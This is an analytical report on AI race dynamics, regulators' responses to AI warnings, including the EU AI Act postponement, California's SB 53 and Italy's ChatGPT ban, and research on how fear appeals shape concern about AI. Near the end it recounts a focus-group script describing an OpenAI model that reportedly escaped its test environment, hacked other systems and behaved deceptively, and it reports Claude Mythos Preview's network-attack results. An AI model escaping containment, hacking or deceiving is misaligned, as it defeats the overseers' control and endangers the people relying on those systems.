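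The six-week delay is harder to reconcile with a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which no company would slow down first. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". But it also protects Anthropic's weights, which a thief could sell to competitors. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic much.

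In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that leading makes AI safer through a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that safe practices are possible and market pressure makes others copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

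Suppose a careful company believes that joining a race its rival has already started would lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%, because others would copy its safeguards. Given that belief, racing is right no matter how bad a disaster would be, even if the company counts the harm to everyone else.

Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes leading a bad trade, because Anthropic's race for more capable AI makes others race too and the safety practices they copy are far from adequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts, though he thinks it works less well. The spread of safety frameworks to 11 other companies supports Amodei's claim that rivals copy, but not his view that the copying outweighs the extra speed, which nobody has measured.

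Rigidity is the weakest of the three as a general explanation. These companies have always raced, so continuing to race doesn't show that fear narrowed their view, and in 2026 they were bringing in outsiders and revising their policies. Rigidity may explain more about how a company acts during the weeks of a code red, or why a manager tells a red team to lose.

Different evidence would favour each explanation:

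- Rigidity would gain support if a company kept racing after learning that its rivals had really slowed down, and its managers had never discussed doing otherwise.
- A prisoner's dilemma would gain support if a company calmly worked out that it could profit from its rivals' restraint, sped up, and still lobbied for a law that would bind everyone.
- Sincere belief would gain support if a company gave up money or its lead for safety when nobody was watching, and shared its safety methods with rivals. The clearest case would be a company with a long lead that used it to slow down, as Anthropic has promised to do.

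Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining from November to January is a first test, because its rivals now know that one competitor has slowed down. If they postpone their own training, the assurance game is the better description. If they use the six weeks to pull ahead, that would fit either a prisoner's dilemma or rigidity, and telling which would require minutes of their managers' discussions. Outsiders can learn how the rivals responded only if those companies publish when they start training, as Anthropic has done.

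## How have regulators responded to warnings about AI?

Some AI companies now want governments to slow everyone down at once, but governments face what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

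Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Suppose that a rule for AI hiring tools would prevent $100 million of harm a year if it targeted the right fault and nothing if it targeted the wrong one. It would cost employers $30 million a year either way. Today the regulator has a 50% chance of picking the right fault. In two years it will know, but by then rebuilding the tools that employers have bought will cost $200 million. The net benefit over ten years would be:

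- Regulate now and never change the rule: 10 × (50 − 30) = $200 million.
- Wait two years: 8 × (100 − 30) − 200 = $360 million.
- Regulate now and correct the rule after two years if it is wrong: 2 × 20 + 8 × 70 − 0.5 × 200 = $500 million.

With these figures, a rule that the regulator can correct is better than waiting as long as the first version has more than a 15% chance of being right. This assumes that the government will correct the rule, not just weaken it when employers complain. If nobody can change the rule, waiting is better.

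### Four explanations for a weak or late response

Officials who respond weakly or late may be rigid, but there are at least three other explanations.

| Explanation | What officials are doing | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | Falling back on familiar tools | They kept using a tool after learning that it did not fit, and never examined others. |
| Deliberate waiting | Holding off until they know more | They said what they needed to find out, set a date and acted when it came. |
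| Lobbying or rivalry between states | Giving companies what they ask for, or trying not to fall behind another country | The decision follows a company's request or a rival's move more closely than it follows the facts about the danger. |
| Deliberate underreaction | Choosing a response they think is too small for the danger | Records of their debate show that they knew this and accepted it. |

The explanations can overlap, since a minister may underreact on purpose because of lobbying. Deliberate underreaction is the hardest explanation to establish, because Maor's test for it requires first-hand accounts from the people who made the decision.

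### The European Union postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the member states gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI inside products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

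The official reason was that companies could not yet find out how to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the new law, attributes this to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to have met the matching requirement, so standards make compliance much easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

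Postponing rules was a familiar approach in the EU. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement that the EU's diplomatic service republished, says that the Commission has put forward ten "omnibus" packages since February 2025 to simplify rules on subjects from farming to cars. But the law containing the postponement also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The process took about seven months from the Commission's proposal, so EU legislators can act quickly when they agree.

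The official reason for the delay is consistent with deliberate waiting, because officials said what was missing and set a date. But the rules will now apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and would have liked the EU to use the delay to rewrite them. Someone who thinks the requirements are right could still share her worry that the EU will face the same problem again in 2027.

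In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives called for a two-year delay, or "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission turned down a general postponement, then proposed one in November. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the industry's demands with the Commission's text. The trade association DigitalEurope, for example, had wanted the high-risk rules delayed until at least 12 months after the standards came out. The groups also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

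The industry got much of what it wanted, though the final law has fixed dates instead of the open-ended formula that DigitalEurope proposed. The comparison does not show that lobbying caused this outcome, because missing standards would have been a reason for delay even without lobbying.

In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), 43 organizations and nine individual experts argued that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. If they are right, lobbying and waiting for standards are compatible explanations for the delay, because companies helped create the gap that justified it. The letter gives little evidence for this, though, and its signatories were campaigning against any postponement.

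Rivalry with other countries also played a part, as officials acknowledged. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the change as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. Evidence of rigidity is weaker, since legislators debated alternatives and added a new prohibition. Deliberate underreaction would require officials to believe that the delay left people poorly protected, but legislators wrote in the law that it does not lower protection.

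It is unclear whether the Commission proposed a delay because the standards were late or because companies lobbied for one, since nobody can observe what it would have done if the standards had arrived on time. A partial test will come in 2027. If the standards are ready then and companies still ask for more time, a second postponement would be much harder to explain as waiting for standards.

The postponement is also weak evidence about how the EU treats warnings that people may lose control over AI, because it left in place the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies that make these models. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. It refers companies instead to a voluntary code of practice, and following the code does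 not earn them the presumption of compliance that following standards would.

### Washington tries to stop the states

In the US, the states have done most of the regulating, while federal politicians have tried to stop them. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and he asked a group of experts to study the question. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

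SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much like those several companies had already adopted voluntarily. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best example of deliberate waiting among these cases. He said what he wanted to learn and who would find out, and he signed a law a year later. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, attributes the veto to immense pressure. It points out that OpenAI opposed the bill 15 months after Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential. Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Newsom that the bill might harm California's economy. Both accounts may be right. The wish for more information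 explains the timing of the second law, and the pressure may explain why it requires less than the first.

SB 53 has already run into the Collingridge dilemma. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold also used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold that was reasonable in 2023 therefore missed some of the most capable models about three years later. The legislature had foreseen this problem, and from 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions. If the legislature follows the department's advice, the law will be close to the third option in the hiring example.

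Federal politicians have tried at least four ways of blocking state laws, which lawyers call preemption:

- In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement, as reported by Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. It did not become law.
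- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.
- In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years.

Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws say that companies cannot cope with 50 sets of rules and that the US must not fall behind China. Most of the tools for preemption are old, since Washington has long sued states and threatened to withhold money from them.

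The 2026 draft federal AI bill would write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would freeze only state laws on AI development and would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Its new measure is a twice-yearly audit of leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to the headline summary of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

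The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

The ten-year ban does not look like an attempt by the federal government to wait for information, because it came with no national rules and no plan to write any. The three-year version fits that explanation better, since regular audits would show Congress what the companies are doing. But a freeze would also keep Congress from learning how laws like California's work in practice.

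Rigidity is a poor explanation too, because federal politicians kept the same goal but changed their method each time. Rivalry with China has the most support, because the administration itself gives it as a reason. Lobbying probably contributed, but the AI Now Institute's evidence mostly concerns California in 2024. This is probably not deliberate underreaction in Maor's sense, because many supporters of preemption seem to believe that regulation is the greater danger, so they would not see their response as too small.

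### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking the service there. The authority said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. A fault had also exposed some users' data ten days before the order.

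The authority used the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018 and was not written with chatbots in mind. In April it published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

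Italy's data protection authority applied an old law to a new product when it banned ChatGPT, but its response was not rigid, because it set conditions for lifting the ban and lifted it once OpenAI had met most of them. It did not wait or underreact either, and it went further than any other European regulator at the time. Some critics accused it of overreacting. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that Italian software developers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. It also found that more people used tools for getting around the ban. The disruption therefore seems to have been short-lived, and users throughout Europe got better information about how their data was used and a way to object. The ban was defensible given what the authority knew in March 2023.

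The case also shows both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. The sign-up page was still easy to change after four months. But even though the regulator acted that quickly, it was too late to stop the model from learning from people's data, and OpenAI said that it could not reliably correct false statements about individuals, only help remove them.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers running a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology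 would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. Its best-known earlier use was in August 2020, when the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which made a sale much harder.

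The details of the controls fit rivalry better than fear of misuse. A criminal who wanted to use a Chinese model for hacking could still reach it over the internet or download one that is already public. The controls would mainly affect foreign companies and governments that want to run the best models themselves, and would give Beijing something to bargain with. Preventing misuse may still be a secondary aim. No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the exemption for public technology may simply be realistic, and licensing would let officials stop a dangerous open-source release.

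The careful exemptions suggest little rigidity, since a ministry that had simply fallen back on its catalogue would probably not have written them. Advance registration could also be a modest form of deliberate waiting, because officials would learn who exports what before they settle the final list. The first refusals would be better evidence than the published draft of how much weight officials gave to each aim. Blocking sales mostly to US allies would suggest rivalry, while blocking models with dangerous abilities regardless of destination would support the ministry's stated aim.

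### A response within days

Financial and cyber authorities reacted much faster to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general sale in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks that same week to make sure they knew about the risk. British financial regulators discussed the model with the national cyber security centre. Within about a week, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own test results. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders.

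Supervisors have long called in bankers during most financial scares. Government testing of AI models is new, and the British institute was founded only in 2023. Neither requires a new law or much money, so even a small chance that the model would help attackers justified both. A meeting does little by itself, because banks still have to find and fix their security flaws.

None of the four explanations for a weak response fits this case well. Rivalry and lobbying had little to do with it, although Anthropic had a commercial interest in a reputation for powerful models. The authorities probably moved fast because the danger was specific, the banks were easy to identify, and supervisors already had the power to summon them. Warnings about losing control over AI have none of these advantages. The speed also depended on Anthropic's choice to announce the danger and let the institute test the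 model. Regulators that rely on companies to disclose dangers may not hear about them from a less open company.

### How much control do people think they have?

The policies that regulators consider possible also depend on how much control they think people have over AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential accounts of AI risk by analysing one text each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's harm to marginalized communities. The paper examines four aspects of the texts, including whether they treat the future as fixed or open to human choice.

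| Text | What happens if nobody intervenes | Who can change it | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | AI almost certainly disempowers or kills everyone. | Governments, by quickly agreeing on a global "off switch" | Gradual rules that fall short of a halt |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Markets and technology make everyone better off. | Entrepreneurs, if governments leave them alone | Almost all regulation |
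| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | AI deepens existing inequality. | Communities, by reshaping AI or refusing to build it | Reform led by existing institutions |

The last column goes slightly beyond what the paper says about each text, but it follows from the paper's argument. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three texts treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the one remedy it recommends. They think this narrows the choices governments consider, because anyone who believes only a global halt can work will see little point in a rule about reporting incidents.

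Their word for this, "determinism", is too strong for at least two of the texts. Saying that disaster will come unless governments act assumes that governments can act, which is not fatalism. MIRI's text presents one response as highly effective and the others as having very little effect, a quality that research on helplessness calls response efficacy. That could still paralyse a minister who thinks the effective response is politically impossible, though it might make other ministers work harder for it.

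Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same assumption in policy. They criticize the EU for sorting AI systems into risk categories in advance, as if the categories would remain correct, and the US for treating 10^26 operations as a sign of danger. Kaplan's figures support the second criticism. The first looks weaker because the EU's categories can change. In 2026, EU legislators added a prohibition and narrowed the definition that decides whether some AI systems count as high-risk.

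They acknowledge that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out. One text for each group is also a small sample. The influence may run the other way, with governments picking whichever account suits a policy they already want. The paper cites Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), which found that official documents from China, the US, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable, a claim that would help a government justify subsidizing its AI industry.

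As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend trying policies on a small scale, recording the harm that AI actually does and revising the rules often, which is close to Collingridge's advice. They answer the objection that endless pilots could lead to "policy paralysis" by citing South Korea's response to the pandemic, in which officials decided quickly and kept correcting their decisions. But South Korea had new case numbers every day, while a government worried about a rare catastrophe may get no feedback until it happens. Nuclear regulators, their other example, learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that a catastrophic AI failure might leave no second chance, and they leave that question open. Their approach therefore suits hiring software better than loss of control, where governments would need to act on near misses and test results.

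### Is policy slower than the public wants?

In a poll published on 8 October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

US federal policy has not kept up with warnings about AI. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but some of them aim to help the industry grow. The EU's AI Act will not take full effect until August 2028, more than seven years after the European Commission proposed it. The poll covered only Americans, so it doesn't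 show whether Europeans mind the delay.

The poll question also measured whether people feel AI is moving too fast, not whether they support a particular law. A nurse who fears for her job and a parent who worries about fake nude images may both agree that it is, but SB 53 would do little for either. The question also doesn't measure how much people care. If 64% are mildly worried and a few companies care intensely, a senator may lose more by voting for a strict rule than by doing nothing.

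Effective lobbying could explain the gap between public opinion and policy, but so could Congress waiting for information or failing to agree on a bill. The poll is evidence against one excuse for inaction, that the two parties' voters want opposite things. To learn whether politicians have reason to act, pollsters would have to ask people which rule they want, what they would give up for it, and whether they would change their vote over it.

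## Which ways of describing AI risk lead people to act?

Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may never do anything about it. Suppose a father reads that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous medical advice. He may become more worried, which researchers would record as concern. He may also favour a law on chatbots for children (policy support), say that he will write to his senator (stated intention), and write the letter (action). Writing a letter takes much more effort than holding an opinion, so a message that worries a lot of people may produce very few letters.

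The best guidance so far is to describe a specific danger and a response that people believe would work, though most of the evidence for this comes from health campaigns. Experiments with messages about AI show that one article or speech can make people more worried, and sometimes more willing to support rules, but they haven't shown that any wording gets people to act.

### What people do with fear

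A fear appeal is a message that frightens people in order to change what they do, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model to explain why such messages sometimes fail. The model, presented in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992), combines several earlier theories.

According to the model, people first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out. If they judge efficacy to be high, they deal with the danger, which Witte calls danger control. Otherwise they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone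 is trying to manipulate them.

In a skin cancer example from *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), a person who feels at risk takes sunscreen to the beach if they trust it, but tries not to think about cancer if they believe it is too late for sunscreen to help. So the threat affects how strongly people react, and efficacy, meaning whether they think they can reduce the threat, affects what they do. Janis and Mann's theory of decisions similarly predicts that people avoid a decision when they have no hope of finding a good option.

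After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, European governments assured people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear plants, only 11% of people wanted to know more about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Witte concluded that the authorities had tried to make the threat seem smaller when they should have told people what to do. An AI company that answers worried customers only by insisting that its models are safe may be making the same mistake.

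The opposite happened with radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people used it because they did not believe their own homes were dangerous.

If a warning offers no remedy, people rely on what they already believe about whether they can do anything. Smokers know others who have quit, so a warning about smoking can work without advice. Hardly anyone has seen people stop a dangerous AI system, so a warning about AI without advice probably leaves most readers feeling powerless.

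Witte expected fear control to be most common with hazards that people find both dreadful and unfamiliar, such as nuclear accidents and DNA technology. Advanced AI probably belongs in this group, though that is an interpretation. Witte also counted angry protests by people living near a reactor as fear control. That classification is doubtful when no one can prevent the danger alone, because protest may be the most effective thing the neighbours can do. Protest may also be the most effective thing individuals can do about AI, so a researcher who treats anger as a sign that a message failed could miss the people it moved to act.

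### Scoring two messages about AI

Witte's model comes with a questionnaire for finding out whether someone is likely to deal with the danger or with their fear. According to The Communication Initiative, a network for people who run development campaigns, it has 12 items, and researchers subtract the total score for threat from the total score for efficacy. A positive result means the person is dealing with the danger, while a negative one means they are dealing with their fear and a campaign should talk only about efficacy from then on.

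Suppose that six items concern threat and six concern efficacy, and that people answer each on a scale from 1 to 5. Each total then lies between 6 and 30. A campaign group sends a nurse one of two messages:

- **Warning only:** "AI companies are racing to build systems that nobody can control. These systems could kill us all within ten years."
- **Warning and remedy:** The same two sentences, followed by: "A bill in your state senate would make companies let outside inspectors test these systems before release. Your senator is undecided, and her office counts every call. Calling takes two minutes."

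The table shows how the nurse might answer. It also includes a more frightening version of the second message that describes how people would die. All the scores are invented.

| Message | Threat | Belief that the response works | Belief that she can do it | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 26 | 5 | 4 | −17 |
| Warning and remedy | 26 | 13 | 15 | +2 |
| Warning and remedy, more frightening | 30 | 13 | 15 | −2 |

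The model predicts that the nurse will try to forget the first message or decide it is exaggerated, and that she will probably make the call after the second. The third offers the same remedy as the second but frightens her past what Witte calls the critical point, where threat starts to outweigh efficacy, so she doesn't call.

The subtraction is crude because it treats one point of threat as equal to one point of efficacy, which may not be true. The result can also mislead on its own. A colleague who thinks AI is harmless might score 8 for threat and 12 for efficacy. His +4 is better than the nurse's result, but he won't call anyone because he sees no danger.

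A person can also score high on one kind of efficacy and low on the other. A man who is sure that he can sign a petition but equally sure that politicians will ignore it might score 15 for the first belief and 3 for the second. With a threat score of 26, his result is −8. He needs a reason to think that petitions work, not encouragement or a shorter form.

### Do fear appeals work?

Psychologists have argued about fear appeals for decades, and two meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) show where they disagree.

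Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The average recipient was therefore closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The average was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that compared them.

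Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a stricter conclusion from only six studies. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (by 0.71). They advised campaigners to use threats only if a pilot study shows that their message raises efficacy.

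The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, while Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour. Messages without a statement about efficacy can also reach people who already know what to do, which may be why such messages still had some effect in the larger analysis. If so, that effect is a poor guide to how people respond to warnings about AI, because few people know of a remedy. But estimates from only six studies could easily be too high or too low.

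"No backfire" is also a claim about averages. In one study that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, on persuading people with bulimia to seek help, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high, with 22 people in each comparison. In another, on exercise, a frightening message worked very well without any statement about efficacy (1.42) but not with one about people's ability to exercise (−0.11), with 40 people in each comparison. Results from studies this small can vary widely by chance, so neither is conclusive, but a campaigner should not assume that a particular message will behave like the average.

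*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, separated the two kinds of efficacy and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had more effect when people were also told that the response works. Telling people that they are able to carry it out made no difference. This finding is not fully independent of the 2015 result, because Albarracín worked on both analyses and more than half of the earlier samples appear in the later one.

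Telling people that they are capable may not convince them. Bigsby and Albarracín report that an earlier meta-analysis found an effect of 0.98 across seven studies of interventions that succeeded in raising both people's belief that the response works and their confidence that they could carry it out. The effect was 0.38 across eight studies of interventions that raised only the first belief. Together the results suggest that confidence in one's own ability matters but is hard to create with a sentence. Research on helplessness is consistent with this, since animals gained protection by controlling a shock themselves.

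The dispute resumed in 2018, when Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Seven groups of researchers published comments, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The dispute continues partly because so few studies measure what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, found 54 articles on frightening messages about vaccines. The messages generally improved attitudes but had less effect on intentions. Only one study counted vaccinations. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

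Computer security is a closer parallel to AI. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,500 people, in five groups, saw different security warnings or none. A prominent, high-threat warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to take precautions than a mild, inconspicuous one. But which group people were in explained only about 2% of the variation in what they intended to do.

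### What makes people more worried about AI?

Concern is the easiest of the four outcomes to change. In 2023 or 2024, Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals misused it or people lost control of it. One version was purely fearful, another was hopeful and described promising work on reducing the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group served as a comparison.

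The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk that AI poses to human existence as extremely high, compared with 2% in the comparison group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of that in the comparison group. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect.

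Johanna warned readers that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that the statistical analysis was messy. A single article represented each emotion, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on large-scale risks to humanity, helped pay for the study.

Talk of extinction might also do harm by distracting people from problems that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who were from the US and the UK according to DIZH, a Swiss research programme on digital change. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more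 worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In all the groups, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

The experiments are large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so this is good evidence that a person can hold both worries at once. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this evidence leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. An agency has a fixed budget, so if a regulator with 40 staff moves ten of them to work on extinction risks, it has ten fewer to check hiring software, even if all 40 care about both.

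*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this wider version of the objection largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. That is reassuring, but that attention might have grown faster without the competition, and nobody can observe that directly. Budgets and staff numbers at particular agencies would be better evidence than the amount of public discussion.

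A live event can also raise concern, at least among those who choose to attend. In March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

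That rise looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The audience was also unusual, since AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked almost the same question in 2023, although that version did not tell them to assume that companies would continue unimpeded. Half of the attendees did not complete both surveys, and the organizers had no comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers and had a book to promote.

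Of the 15 people in the audience who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts tend to lower their estimates, but it would be unsurprising if people who already know the arguments changed their estimates less than people hearing them for the first time.

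Real incidents may be more convincing than predictions. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of dial tests, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. In the first round, they heard a script that gave warnings from the heads of AI companies as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

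For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In the firm's account, an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this had a large effect and people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

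The explanation is plausible, because a real break-in is easier to imagine than a prediction and doesn't require anyone to trust an executive with something to sell. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI dehumanizes them. Engagious published no sample size and named no client, so readers can't tell whether the client wanted a particular answer. The groups also left out people with moderate views, who may decide elections.

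### What makes people support rules?

Fear increased support for policy less than it increased concern. Johanna asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support relative to the comparison group. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

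Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would be effective and found the article more credible, and both seemed to increase their support for regulation. Frightened people also supported regulation more, so hope did not work by replacing fear. Witte's model would predict this, since the article described the same danger and added something that might be done about it. This explanation of why the article worked is weaker than the experiment, because Johanna assigned the articles at random but not the belief that regulation works, and people who already like regulation are likely to say that it works.

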